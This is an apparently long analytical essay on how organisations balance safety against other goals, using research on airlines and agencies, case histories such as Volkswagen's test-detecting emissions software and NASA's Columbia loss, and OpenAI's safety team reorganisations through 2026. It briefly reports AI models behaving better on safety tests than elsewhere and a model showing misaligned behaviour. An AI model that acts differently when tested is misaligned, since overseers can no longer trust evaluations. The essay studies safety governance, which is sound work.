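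That fits poorly with paradox theory, because Lewis and Smith expect a neglected goal to cause the organisation problems later. In Oregon it mostly didn't, as an economist would expect where workers bear much of the harm. Airlines differ because a crash frightens customers. A frontier lab could be in either position, depending on whether the people its model harms are also the people it needs to please.

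### Adding more goals

Safety and profit are rarely an organisation's only goals. In *What do multiple objectives really mean for performance*, Obloj and Sengul (2020) used data on French manufacturers' objectives and results to test two predictions. The first was that a firm does better on a measure when it makes that measure an objective, and the second was that it does worse on that measure as the number of its other objectives grows. Both predictions held for most objectives.

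This supports a simple economic account in which attention is limited and each new goal takes some of it. But firms choose their own objectives, and a firm might adopt a new one because it is already struggling. Obloj and Sengul also found that having several objectives eases the trade-offs between them and helps firms do well on more than one measure. So a lab that formally adopts safety as a goal should do better on safety than one that doesn't, then lose some of that gain whenever it adds another priority, such as a new consumer product.

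Later work addressed who should pursue each objective. Strategic Management Society's *Moving from purpose to objectives to performance* uses a computer model to compare firms whose managers divide the objectives among themselves with firms whose managers all pursue every one. The researchers call the potential gain from sharing objectives the "common purpose advantage". Dividing objectives resembles structural separation, while sharing them resembles contextual ambidexterity. Because the model is a simulation, it can show only that such an advantage is possible.

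### Agencies that support and restrain the same people

Government agencies offer a closer parallel to safety teams, because many have a legal duty to restrain others. In *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, Carrigan (2018) found that, across a broad set of American federal agencies, those with more programmes performed worse. The main reason was that an agency with many programmes is more likely to have to both support and restrain the same target, as the US Atomic Energy Commission once did with nuclear power. Staff at these agencies were less sure how their work related to the agency's priorities, which partly explained the worse performance.

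Carrigan began this research in a 2012 thesis, *Structured to Fail*, which later became a book. It concerns agencies that combine regulation with other work, such as collecting revenue or promoting an industry. The data came from the Program Assessment Rating Tool, which the White House budget office used to grade almost every federal programme between 2002 and 2008. Carrigan used the half of each grade that measured whether a programme had achieved its goals.

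The book covers 144 agencies and 1,062 programmes. According to a review from the Cato Institute, agencies that mixed regulation with other work scored 32% lower on average than other regulators and 17% lower than agencies that did not regulate at all. The agencies that only regulated therefore had the highest average score of the three groups, so regulation was not simply harder to do well.

Agencies that mixed regulatory and non-regulatory work did equally badly at both. This contradicts both the common view and the idea of absorption, which hold that regulation suffers while the other goal does well. Agencies that combined different kinds of non-regulatory work mostly did no worse than agencies with one kind, so complexity alone was not the problem.

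In *Performance Budgeting*, Congress's auditors objected that the tool used for the grades relied on subjective terms and that examiners answered its questions inconsistently. Carrigan replies that random mistakes would hide a real difference between agencies rather than create a false one. Bias would matter only if examiners systematically marked down mixed agencies, which seems unlikely because they usually graded each programme separately. He also controlled for each agency's funding, political leaning and parent department.

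The tool graded programmes against goals that agencies had helped to set, which is a more serious problem for studying absorption. An agency that had quietly given up on strict regulation could set itself easy regulatory targets and meet them.

In Carrigan's thesis, mixed agencies still performed worse after he allowed for how well employees understood the connection between their tasks and the agency's goals, so confusion about priorities was only part of the explanation. But he argues that combining the roles can be better than dividing them when the tasks require close coordination. The 2018 article adds that the usual remedies have disadvantages. Ranking the goals can lead staff to neglect the lower-ranked one, and separating the staff can prevent them from working together.

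### The Minerals Management Service and the Gulf oil spill

Carrigan's main case is the Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling, promoted offshore energy development and collected revenue from oil and gas companies. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded, and several million barrels of oil spilled into the Gulf of Mexico. Ken Salazar, who headed the agency's parent department, announced that the agency's "three distinct and conflicting missions" had to be divided. By October 2011 the department had replaced the agency with three others.

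Carrigan thinks this diagnosis was largely wrong about revenue. The department had created the agency in 1982 partly because an older one, the US Geological Survey, had neglected revenue collection. To avoid repeating that failure, the new agency kept its revenue staff well apart from its offshore energy staff. Carrigan reviewed decades of congressional hearings and budgets and found little evidence that revenue collection had weakened the regulation of drilling.

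Regulation and energy development were much closer together. This was also deliberate, because two separate agencies had previously failed to coordinate the work. Carrigan accepts that the arrangement made it possible for development to take priority over safety, but he attributes the agency's emphasis on development mainly to politicians and public opinion. According to the Cato Institute review, Congress nearly abolished the agency a little over a decade after its creation. A 1995 law to encourage deepwater drilling then gave it a mission to lease more of the seabed, and the money that followed kept Congress and the industry content until the explosion.

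Politics and structure are hard to separate this neatly. Political pressure for more drilling may have affected safety decisions so easily because the same part of the agency handled both leasing and safety. An independent safety regulator would have faced the same pressure from Congress, but its staff would have had no leases to sell. We can't tell from a single case how it would have behaved.

Still, Carrigan's account improves on the advice to separate opposed kinds of work and join them at the top. Separation worked for revenue collection because it required little contact with drilling inspectors, but it had already failed for development and regulation, which depended on each other's information. In a lab, approving a release may be more like revenue collection, since a reviewer needs the test results but not daily contact with the developers. Alignment training is more like development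 and regulation. Whichever design a lab chooses, its investors and directors can push it towards faster releases, much as Congress pushed the agency towards more leases.

### When a safety goal loses ground

Safety is probably most at risk when a company narrowly misses an important target. Caskey and Ozel's result agrees with Madsen's, although the industries, targets and injuries were different. AI labs try to meet revenue forecasts and release dates and to match rivals' benchmark scores, and any of these targets could have the same effect. The multitask model would predict less safety work whenever rewards for capability rise, but it doesn't by itself explain why companies that comfortably beat their targets are safer than those that only just reach them.

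Organisations also give safety less priority when they can survive the harm. That ability is the most consistent difference between the airlines that sold suspect planes and the large Oregon companies that tolerated injuries. This implies that a lab's wealth can either help or hurt safety. A rich lab can afford more testing and has less need to hurry, but it can also survive a scandal that would ruin a smaller rival.

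Carrigan's findings on agencies suggest a further danger in asking the same people to help a development team and to restrain it, as when safety researchers spend months improving a model and then have to judge whether it is fit for release. In the companies Caskey and Ozel studied, the damage was limited by unions, insurers and government customers, which had power of their own over the firm. Most safety teams have no such ally unless a board, regulator or large customer acts as one.

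These findings support the economic explanations but do not directly test the paradox theorists' main advice, because none of the researchers measured whether leaders accepted the tension between their goals as permanent.

### Why the numbers don't transfer to labs

Madsen could find a pattern because he had data on 915 accidents. Catastrophic harm from a frontier model would be rare by comparison, and no series of such accidents exists. Suppose five labs each operate for ten years without a catastrophe. If the risk at each lab were 1% a year, this record would still occur about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). If the risk were 0.1% a year, it would occur about 95% of the time. Fifty lab-years without a catastrophe would thus do little to distinguish between risks that differ tenfold.

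Smaller incidents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, are more common, so researchers could count those instead. For airlines, Madsen found the same pattern in minor incidents as in accidents. Nobody knows whether that would hold for AI, where catastrophes and ordinary failures may have mostly different causes. A lab that monitors its models more closely will also find more incidents, so a rising count could mean that safety is improving.

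The survival motive may also be weaker for extreme harm. A company can lose no more than it is worth, so if a disaster could cost the world ten times that amount, even a company that cares deeply about its survival has reason to worry about only a tenth of the loss. The airlines Gaba and Greve studied changed their fleets after an accident, but a lab might not get the chance to learn from one.

Researchers with access to a lab could instead study decisions that precede any accident. They could record how many days of testing each model received, how many planned tests the lab dropped and how often it overruled a warning, then compare releases close to a deadline or a rival's launch with other releases. A lab makes many such decisions each year, so a pattern like the one Madsen found could appear long before any catastrophe.

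## Case histories outside AI: dual mandates that held and dual mandates that collapsed

Case histories can show how people inside an organisation let safety lose ground, while statistics on airlines and agencies show only when this tends to happen. Researchers and investigators have reconstructed what happened at a corporate research lab, a carmaker, a nuclear agency, a space agency and a small data-entry business in Cambodia. The Cambodian business kept both of its goals for more than a decade. The other four failed in different ways, and seven people died in the space agency's case.

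### A research lab that swung between research and products

In 1970 a large American technology company set up a research lab to produce radical inventions and to help its product divisions make money fairly soon. In *Juggling Paradoxical Goals*, Gotsi, Andriopoulos and colleagues (2026) use the pseudonyms TechLab for the lab and Tech for its parent. They divide the lab's history into three phases, drawing on 311 documents from the private archive of its chief technologist and 78 books and articles.

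From 1970 to 1987, Tech's executives asked the lab to invent "the office of the future" and to contribute to products, but didn't say how much or by when. The scientists explored, which was what they did best. They became famous for it, but competitors and companies in other industries brought most of their inventions to market. One product manager called the lab "Tech University", and the lab's leaders replied that the product divisions were afraid of risk. Tech's executives imposed few deadlines or penalties.

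Then Tech's profits fell, and in 1988 its executives investigated why the lab's inventions had earned so little. They set specific commercial targets but left the research goals vague, closed projects that seemed unlikely to lead to a product, and cut the budget. Afraid for their reputation, the researchers overcorrected, committing to aggressive schedules and wanting every project to be a "home run". One team built its first prototype within six months and a more complex one within the next eighteen, whereas some earlier research had run for ten years without moving to a new phase. In 1990 a team leader complained that people talked about publishing but that the lab rewarded only patents.

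By 1992 the chief technologist was warning that the lab might become an ordinary development department. Tech's executives responded by naming specific themes for exploratory research, but they kept the commercial targets and went on praising the lab for meeting them. The chief executive congratulated the chief technologist on ending the lab's reputation as a "black hole". In a 1997 survey, staff described a reluctance to make daring decisions or start big projects. Tech tried to find investors for the lab, failed, and made it an independent company in 2002.

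Gotsi and colleagues argue that these interventions backfired because they treated symptoms. The executives demanded more products when they saw too few, then more research when that fell short. They never seriously asked whether one lab could do both on the terms they had set. In 1990, a team leader described the problem as a choice between frontier research that Tech would hardly use and useful engineering that was hardly research. Each time, people also remembered the previous intervention. Researchers who had lost projects and money for exploring freely were unlikely to start again just because a new plan called for it.

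The multitask model can explain much of this without anxiety or defences. In the first phase, the researchers could win scientific fame by exploring and lost little by ignoring products. In the second, their budgets depended on products. In the third, the executives changed the stated research goal but left the rewards mostly unchanged, and the researchers behaved much as before. Gotsi and colleagues add a second plausible explanation, the memory of past punishment. To separate the two, Tech would have had to reward daring research generously for a few years and see whether the staff stayed cautious.

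The evidence has other limits. The archive belonged to the person who ran the lab, so it may make the parent company look worse than it was, and it ends in 1998. Gotsi and colleagues sorted the documents using Lewis's list of defences, so the case illustrates paradox theory more than it tests it. The case also gives little support to the claim that one-sided responses are fleeting, because the first imbalance lasted 17 years and ended when money ran short.

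Still, the sequence is a useful warning for a frontier lab. If a chief executive demands caution after an incident and speed after a rival's launch, the staff may learn only which goal they can neglect that year without penalty, even though the executive may believe the two demands balance each other.

### Volkswagen and the false mastery of paradox

Volkswagen wanted a diesel car that was fast, cheap and clean. According to PBS, the company bet on small diesels in the early 2000s, even though the usual equipment for cleaning diesel exhaust was bulky and expensive in a compact car. Martin Winterkorn, who became chief executive in 2007, planned to overtake Toyota by selling more than 10 million cars a year. UVA Darden's *VW Emissions and the 3 Factors That Drive Ethical Breakdown* explains that the plan meant tripling sales in the United States, where the cars had to pass a strict emissions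 test.

The cars passed because their software detected the test and turned up the pollution controls while it lasted. On the road they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to Fortune, and for seven years the company advertised them as environmentally friendly. Up to 11 million diesel cars were involved, according to Cave (2016) in *VW*.

After American regulators became suspicious, Volkswagen used a recall to make the software better at recognising tests, according to the Qatar Tribune. California's regulator tested the recalled cars in June 2015 and found that their emissions rose after about 23 minutes of driving, one minute after the standard test would have ended. The regulator then demanded to see the code.

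*Managing Impressions Rather Than Emissions* (Gaim, Clegg and Cunha, 2021) calls this false mastery of a paradox. Real mastery would mean meeting the conflicting demands in practice, for instance with a cheaper and smaller exhaust system. Volkswagen promised to meet them all, but led customers and regulators to believe it had done so while the conflict remained unresolved. Gaim and colleagues trace the danger to stretch goals, targets far beyond what an organisation can currently do. An earlier article, *Mission impossible* (2017), warns that such goals attract managers because they promise so much, but also set off processes that managers struggle to control.

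This finding is awkward for paradox theorists, as Gaim and colleagues intend. They complain that researchers tend to idealise paradoxical thinking, and warn organisations against overconfidence in their ability to embrace a paradox. The experiments on paradoxical frames measured originality, and a program that detects tests is also original in a sense.

Other explanations of the fraud put less weight on the stretch goal. In MPR News' *How VW's drive to be No. 1 may have put it in reverse* (2015), some analysts said Winterkorn bullied engineers until they cheated to keep their jobs and bonuses. Another interviewee doubted this and thought ambitious managers wanted to please the people at the top. A third pointed out that Volkswagen was cutting costs while spending huge sums on diesel development. The Conversation's *The Volkswagen scandal* suggests that pollution specialists in the industry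 had come to regard breaking the rules as normal. The diesel plan also predated Winterkorn's sales target, so the target may have increased the pressure but can't have created the problem.

An economist would question whether the goal was impossible. The equipment for a clean diesel existed, but The Conversation argues that meeting the American limits would have added a cost customers would not tolerate. If so, Volkswagen could have built a clean and fast car at a higher price, or left the American diesel market to others. Its managers faced a trade-off and refused to give anything up. They got away with this for years because drivers notice speed and price every day, while regulators mostly measured emissions in a test of known length.

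A frontier lab could end up with the same illusion without committing fraud. As the blackmail research showed, a model can do better on a safety test without behaving better elsewhere. A lab under pressure to announce a model as both its most capable and its safest might not check for this, and its leaders could sincerely believe that they no longer had to choose between safety and capability.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

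From 1954, American law made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both encouraging nuclear power and regulating its safety. Its officials tried to protect the public without regulating so heavily that they held back a new industry. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the safety work two decades later, calls this "a difficult goal to achieve" in *Our History*.

The agency's own experts saw the problem as early as December 1960, when the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Regulation and Safety of Nuclear Reactors* recommended separating promotion from regulation "at the highest level practicable". The committee considered two separate agencies but for the time being preferred two groups inside the Commission. One commissioner would take a special interest in safety, and the staff who reviewed and inspected reactors would be entirely separate from the staff who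 developed them. The committee also wanted the safety staff to have access to the agency's safety research and some influence over it. Without that, reviewers would depend on the promotional side to decide which dangers to investigate.

The Commission followed much of this advice. According to *A History of the Atomic Energy Commission*, in 1961 the Commission moved its regulatory staff from the general manager to a director of regulation, who reported directly to the commissioners. Two years later the regulators moved to a different town. In a letter of April 1961, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards repeated that separation was desirable. It also thought any of three proposed arrangements could work if the leaders and staff were good enough.

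This was close to the design that O'Reilly and Tushman later recommended to companies, but it did not save the agency. During the 1960s, more and more critics called its rules on radiation, reactor safety, plant siting and the environment too lax, while power companies built more and larger reactors. From January 1972 to July 1973 the agency held long public hearings on reactor safety, which showed how unsettled some of the technical questions were. By 1974 supporters and opponents of nuclear power agreed that the agency should be split, and in October President Gerald Ford signed the law that abolished it.

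Internal separation was not enough, mainly because it moved the conflict up to the commissioners, who had the final say on every licence. The law still told them to promote the industry, so even if a regulator in another town wrote an independent assessment, the people who acted on it had both jobs. When they made a sound decision, outsiders couldn't tell whether the reason was safety or growth. In a business, you can eventually tell from customers and profits whether a senior team has balanced its goals well. But when a nuclear agency does its job, there are no accidents, and critics can put that down to luck.

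Much about this explanation is uncertain. The NRC reports what the critics said without deciding whether the rules were too weak, so the Atomic Energy Commission may have lost public trust more than control of safety. Congress also wanted the reorganisation to bring scattered energy research together in one agency. Historians working for the successor agencies wrote much of the detailed record. One of them states that the NRC placed no restrictions on the work, but a regulator has an obvious interest in a history that shows why it was needed.

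The split created a regulator with a single mission, but arguments about radiation standards and reactor design continued. In March 1979, four years after the NRC opened, about half of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, though the plant did not release a large amount of dangerous radiation. Afterwards the NRC paid much more attention to operator training, emergency planning and how small equipment failures can grow into severe accidents. Removing the conflict of interest had not been enough to focus regulators on these problems. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) adds that both the NRC and the Department of Energy, which had absorbed the research and development side, had to survive efforts to dismantle them in the early 1980s. An agency with one mission may be more independent, but it can also have fewer allies when politicians want to cut it.

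In an AI lab, the chief executive is the closest parallel to the commissioners. A safety team can have its own budget, floor and reporting line and still send its findings to someone who is also responsible for launching the model. Splitting the team off completely would solve that problem but distance testers from developers, which was the difficulty in offshore drilling.

### Columbia and the independent technical authority

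NASA lost two space shuttles. The first, Challenger, broke apart after launch in 1986 when a rubber seal failed in cold weather. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) stresses that some people at NASA and its contractors already knew about the risk. It cites the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who called the underlying process the "normalization of deviance", in which people notice a small fault, see nothing terrible follow, and gradually come to treat the fault as acceptable.

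NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003 because of a different fault. During launch in January, a piece of foam insulation broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died. That August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's organisational culture was as responsible for the accident as the foam. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. Engineers wanted photographs of the wing while Columbia was in orbit but did not get them.

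The Board's report examined schedule pressure. NASA had promised to launch a key section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, partly to convince the White House and Congress that it could keep the station on time and within budget. Managers had a screensaver that counted down to the date. A few months before Columbia's last flight, foam had damaged another shuttle's booster, and managers let the next flights go ahead before the investigation was finished. The Board thought the deadline might have influenced how managers treated both that strike and the one on Columbia. It could hardly make a stronger claim, because hurried managers seldom record that they are lowering their standards.

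Many of NASA's safety staff were funded by the programmes they were supposed to check, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that those who attended the meetings about the foam were passive. It therefore recommended an independent technical authority, funded directly by headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or schedule. This authority would set the shuttle's technical requirements and have sole power to waive them, decide which events counted as anomalies, and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch.

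These powers go well beyond what the Atomic Energy Commission gave its regulators. A manager can ignore a safety adviser who recommends a delay. Under the Board's proposal, a manager who wanted to fly with a known fault would need permission from someone who gained nothing from flying on time. The power to define an anomaly may matter just as much, because once managers had classified foam strikes as a maintenance issue, nobody had to stop a launch over them.

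An investigating board knows the outcome, which makes the warnings look clearer than they did at the time. It also studies one accident closely and hears much less about the times when managers overruled similar worries and were right. The later flight record doesn't prove the reforms worked, either. The first shuttle to fly after the accident, in 2005, also shed a large piece of foam. All 22 missions after the accident returned safely, but NASA had lost two shuttles in the 113 flights up to then. At that rate, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would still have been about two in three.

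Managers in other industries have also relied too much on past success. Kroll and colleagues describe how business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities around a new subsystem on its 737 MAX-8. Boeing told regulators that the subsystem had performed well on a military tanker, but it worked differently on the new aircraft. Pilots did not know about key differences, and fatal accidents followed. A lab makes the same argument when it cites its last model's good record as it releases the next one, and new models differ from old ones in ways that even their developers don't fully know.

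### Digital Divide Data and its guardrails

Digital Divide Data began in Cambodia in 2001 as a business with a social purpose. It hired disadvantaged people to type and process data for paying clients, helped fund their education, and then helped them move to better jobs. Its commercial and social missions clashed, as its founders had expected, because clients wanted fast and accurate work and some of the first applicants typed about eight words a minute.

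Smith and Besharov (2019), in *Bowing before Dual Gods*, studied the organisation's first ten years through 34 interviews, several visits and meetings, and more than 3,000 documents. They attribute its survival to a combination of fixed and flexible elements. The leaders stayed committed to both missions but kept changing what each mission meant and how they pursued it. They also had fixed supports, which Smith and Besharov call "guardrails". These were separate goals and measures for each mission, managers and directors with experience of one or the other, and outside partners who cared about one of the two. When the leaders drifted too far towards one mission, somebody attached to the other complained.

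The most dramatic complaint came in October 2004, when a new board member with business experience read the accounts and told the others they would run out of money in less than three months. Until then the leaders had favoured the social mission, hired many people with very few skills and dreamed of opening offices in rural villages. The following March the board spent four hours discussing five versions of the social mission. It decided to build a viable business first and to create opportunities for disadvantaged people within it.

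Over the next three years the leaders set numerical targets for both missions, such as $1 million in annual revenue and 100 more employees moving on to jobs that paid at least $100 a month. They accounted for business and social costs separately and appointed a full-time director for the social mission. They also found a partner that tested school-leavers' aptitude and asked how many sheep and goats their families owned, so the leaders could hire people who were both able and poor.

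In 2008 a planned review showed that the business was healthy but the social mission was not expanding enough. Board members and a large donor, the Skoll Foundation, pushed for expansion, and the leaders began planning to enter new countries. By 2010 the organisation employed about 500 people, covered its operating costs from $2 million in revenue and had helped more than 400 employees into better-paid jobs. Smith and Besharov report that it was still pursuing both missions in 2015, when it had more than 1,200 employees.

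A sceptic could see the 2005 decision as an early stage of absorption, in which the leaders had promised to help the most disadvantaged, found this too expensive, and redefined the mission as helping disadvantaged people who could also do profitable work. The organisation's other actions count against this reading. It went on paying for scholarships and other benefits, and in 2005 it asked a general manager to resign for repeatedly putting efficiency ahead of employees' development. But in the first few years, flexibility alone would have looked much the same whether it was saving the social mission or eroding it. Separate accounts and targets helped the board tell which was happening.

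Donations also made the balance easier. Donors supported the social mission throughout, and in 2009 the leaders planned to fund employee benefits with profits and up to $500,000 in donations. An economist would say that the mission survived because of this funding. The people the mission served were also employees of the organisation. When employees read in a newspaper that they earned about 40 cents an hour, they formed a union and complained to the leaders, who changed the personnel policies. Most of the people a frontier model might harm have no such access to the lab.

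Smith and Besharov say they chose the case because it was an unusual success, and they doubt that such success is easy or common. The founder was still chief executive when they wrote, so they couldn't tell whether the arrangement would survive under a successor. One of them was the founder's friend and colleague, and Smith had helped to create paradox theory. At a retreat that both researchers attended, managers called their organisation "essentially a paradox". That may have been the managers' own idea, but it is weaker evidence because the researchers were present. Better evidence came in 2015, when a new president who didn't know about the study asked the board what the guardrails were. The leaders wrote down the limits that the social mission placed on the president's work and created two senior posts to defend the mission.

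### Comparing the five cases

| Case | Separation | Leadership integration | Power to stop | Feasibility of the joint goal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TechLab, 1970–2002 | Separate lab | Weak; the parent pushed one goal at a time | Parent's executives, who used it against research | Doubtful on the parent's terms | Each goal dominated in turn, then the parent gave up the lab |
| Volkswagen diesels | None; the same engineers had to meet every demand | Leaders demanded everything and chose nothing | Outside regulators, whom the software deceived | Not at the price and size Volkswagen wanted | Fraud in up to 11 million cars |
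| Atomic Energy Commission | Separate staff from 1961, separate offices from 1963 | Commissioners answered for both goals | Commissioners, through licences | Disputed | Congress abolished it in 1974 |
| NASA before Columbia | Safety staff, often paid by the programmes they checked | Shuttle managers answered for safety, cost and schedule | Mostly the same managers | Doubtful with that deadline and budget | Loss of the shuttle and seven lives |
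| Digital Divide Data, 2001–2015 | One organisation with separate targets, accounts and advocates | Strong; leaders accepted both missions | The board; no formal veto for either side | Feasible after leaders revised it, with donations | Both missions continued |

The degree of separation between the two goals doesn't distinguish the mandates that held from those that collapsed. TechLab and the nuclear regulators had more of it than Digital Divide Data, a Cambodian organisation that ran both missions through the same offices. Digital Divide Data kept the information about each goal separate, so its leaders could see when one was being neglected. This costs less than a separate unit, and a lab could copy it by publishing what it spends on safety work that doesn't improve a product.

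Shared leadership doesn't clearly explain which dual mandates held either, because the nuclear commissioners and the leaders in Cambodia both answered for two goals. The Cambodian leaders could redefine their goals over a long meeting and had donors who wanted the social mission to succeed, while the commissioners worked under a law they couldn't change. In both cases, a lot depended on the people watching the leaders and what they could withhold.

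The case for a formal veto rests on mistakes that are fast or irreversible. Digital Divide Data had no veto, but the worst mistake its leaders could make was to go bankrupt, and a director who read the accounts could see that coming in time to recover. Persuasion works when mistakes are slow and reversible like this. NASA's managers had about two weeks between the foam strike and the shuttle's return, and they did not find out how bad the damage was in that time.

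Researchers chose all five cases because something remarkable had happened, so the cases can't show how often dual mandates fail or how much any design improves the odds. For example, if 80 of 100 organisations with two missions had guardrails, and a quarter survived both among those with guardrails and among those without, there would be 25 survivors. Anyone who studied only the survivors would find guardrails in 20 of the 25, but 60 of the 75 failures would have had them too, which is the same proportion.

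Feasibility separates the cases better than any other column in the table, but it is also the easiest to fill in with hindsight, because a failed project can look as if it was always impossible. Volkswagen's engineers did have evidence at the time, since they knew what the exhaust equipment cost and how much room it took up, and TechLab's staff wrote memos about the choice they faced. Leaders in both cases could have asked for less or paid for more, but they kept the goal and increased the pressure. In Cambodia the leaders also began with a goal they couldn't afford. The board chair joked that the "thatched hut dream" might really be a nightmare, and the leaders gave up the village offices after visiting possible sites and learning what it would take to run them.

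## OpenAI: from separate safety teams to safety inside research

OpenAI has tried several of the designs in these case histories within about three years. In 2023 it had separate teams for different kinds of safety work. By August 2026 it had closed at least three such teams, and its safety staff reported to an executive responsible for both research and safety. That month it held back its most advanced model under a rule it had written in advance, then released the model four weeks later.

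### Four teams and how they ended

OpenAI's head of trust and safety, Dave Willner, stepped down in July 2023. By December the company had given up looking for a successor and was replacing the division with three groups, according to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team, creating three separate groups* (2023). Safety Systems worked on deploying models safely, Preparedness assessed models for dangers, and Superalignment worked on aligning AI more intelligent than people.

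OpenAI had announced its Superalignment team that July, led by Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist and a co-founder, and Jan Leike, a longtime safety researcher. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, for use over four years. Fortune reported that the team never got it, according to Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry. Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the team's share would have shrunk as the company added more chips. If OpenAI's computing power tripled in two years, for example, the promised amount would fall from 20% to less than 7% of the total.

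Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike said that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*. John Schulman, another co-founder, led alignment work until August, when he left for Anthropic.

Many of their colleagues left too. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit in April, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 remained of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He thought those who left were "individually giving up" rather than protesting together. This is one critic's estimate, and it may leave out new recruits or people who did similar work under other titles.

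AGI Readiness, led by Miles Brundage, advised on whether OpenAI and the rest of the world could cope with AGI. It closed when Brundage resigned in October 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that its economic researchers moved under OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, but that Brundage did not specify where the others would go. Brundage cited publishing restrictions as one reason for leaving, and wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI. His team could only advise, so closing it removed no one's power to stop a release.

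Altman created the Mission Alignment team in September 2024 under Joshua Achiam, who reported directly to him. OpenAI said the team's purpose was to keep AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values" (Ropek, 2026, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*). Gizmodo treats the team as the apparent successor to Superalignment, though Altman had described a broader job that included the company's culture. OpenAI closed the team in February 2026, reassigned its members and made Achiam "chief futurist". Achiam resigned in July.

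The Preparedness team lasted longest. OpenAI set it up in late 2023 to track catastrophic risks in cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomous behaviour, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company's Preparedness Framework defines levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards a model needs when it reaches them. In July 2024 OpenAI moved the team's first head, Aleksander Mądry, to research on reasoning. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all".

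Mądry's successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, gave up the post in spring 2025 to work on healthcare applications. OpenAI then divided the preparedness work among several teams and moved decisions about risk to the Safety Advisory Group, a staff committee whose leader serves a one-year term. Early in 2026 it hired a new head of preparedness, Dylan Scandinaro, who had lost the title by August.

| Team | Remit | Reporting line | Resources | End |
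|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment, July 2023 to May 2024 | Aligning AI more intelligent than people | The chief scientist was one of its two leaders | Pledge of 20% of the computing power secured by July 2023, which it reportedly never got | OpenAI disbanded it as both leaders left |
| AGI Readiness, to October 2024 | Advice on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI | Unclear | Unclear | Staff moved to other teams when its leader resigned |
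| Mission Alignment, September 2024 to February 2026 | Keeping the company and its models true to the mission | Altman, at first | Unclear | Staff moved to other roles |
| Preparedness, from late 2023 | Catastrophic risks | Since summer 2026, separate leads under the head of safety | Unclear | Disputed |

Access to senior people didn't protect these teams. Mission Alignment began with direct access to the chief executive, and Sutskever sat on OpenAI's board when Superalignment began.

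### The reorganisation of July 2026

Zeff reported in Wired in July 2026 that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, was leaving after a reorganisation. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, had told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams before, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese.

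In his memo, Chen gave speed as the reason. He wrote that OpenAI was training models more often and releasing them on much shorter cycles, which had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety" than ever before. In a public statement, he said that safety staff should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. That week OpenAI had released GPT-5.6, its best model yet for autonomous coding, and had acknowledged that the model showed worrying forms of misaligned behaviour compared with earlier models.

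Heidecke had been responsible for model alignment and testing for dangerous capabilities, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). Stan notes that OpenAI had already put its safety organisation under a research leader once in the previous two years, so people who worked there through both changes had reason to doubt that the new arrangement would last.

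Sandhini Agarwal, who had chaired the Safety Advisory Group, also left in July, and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left in August. The number of safety leaders who left is striking, but OpenAI was replacing much of its senior management. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that the chief revenue officer, the former chief operating officer and Altman's deputy all left within about a month, as the company prepared to go public. One source called this a long-overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders.

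### The dispute over Preparedness

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July, which OpenAI denied. A spokesperson said in Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) that the company had "strong research leaders" for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain as head of safety. Engadget understood that the only change was that Scandinaro had lost the title, and it apologised for its earlier version of the story.

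The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI preparedness team* that both sides agree senior staff in existing teams now look after separate risks, but disagree about whether this still counts as a team. According to Constantin, nobody seems to have lost a job, so the expertise probably remained.

Constantin objects that "no single team now holds the whole picture". Suppose a model falls just short of the danger level in both cybersecurity and self-improvement. Each specialist could truthfully report that the model had not reached that level, but a model that can almost break into well-protected systems and almost improve itself might be more dangerous than one would think from either report alone. OpenAI could reply that Jain sees all the reports, which would be a reasonable answer if Jain had the time and authority to ask for tests of the capabilities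 together.

The quarrel over the word matters less given the team's history. OpenAI distributed its preparedness work in 2025, hired a new head in 2026, and divided the work again that summer. Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* links the latest change to a share sale that could value the company at $1 trillion. OpenAI reportedly described the change as "streamlining". Both explanations could be true, because a company that wants to look simpler to investors might also have sensible reasons to merge overlapping safety teams.

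### For and against safety inside research

Chen's argument is strongest for alignment. OpenAI says it improved Astra's alignment through changes at several stages, from how it chose pretraining data to how it graded answers in reinforcement learning. A separate team that received the finished model could not have made those changes. The surveys of ambidextrous firms also suggest that separate units need close links with the rest of the company. In offshore drilling, two agencies that needed each other's information coordinated badly.

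Shorter release cycles strengthen the case for putting safety work inside research teams. A team with a week to test a model needs to know in advance which parts of the training changed and where problems are likely. Someone who attended the planning meetings can start with those parts.

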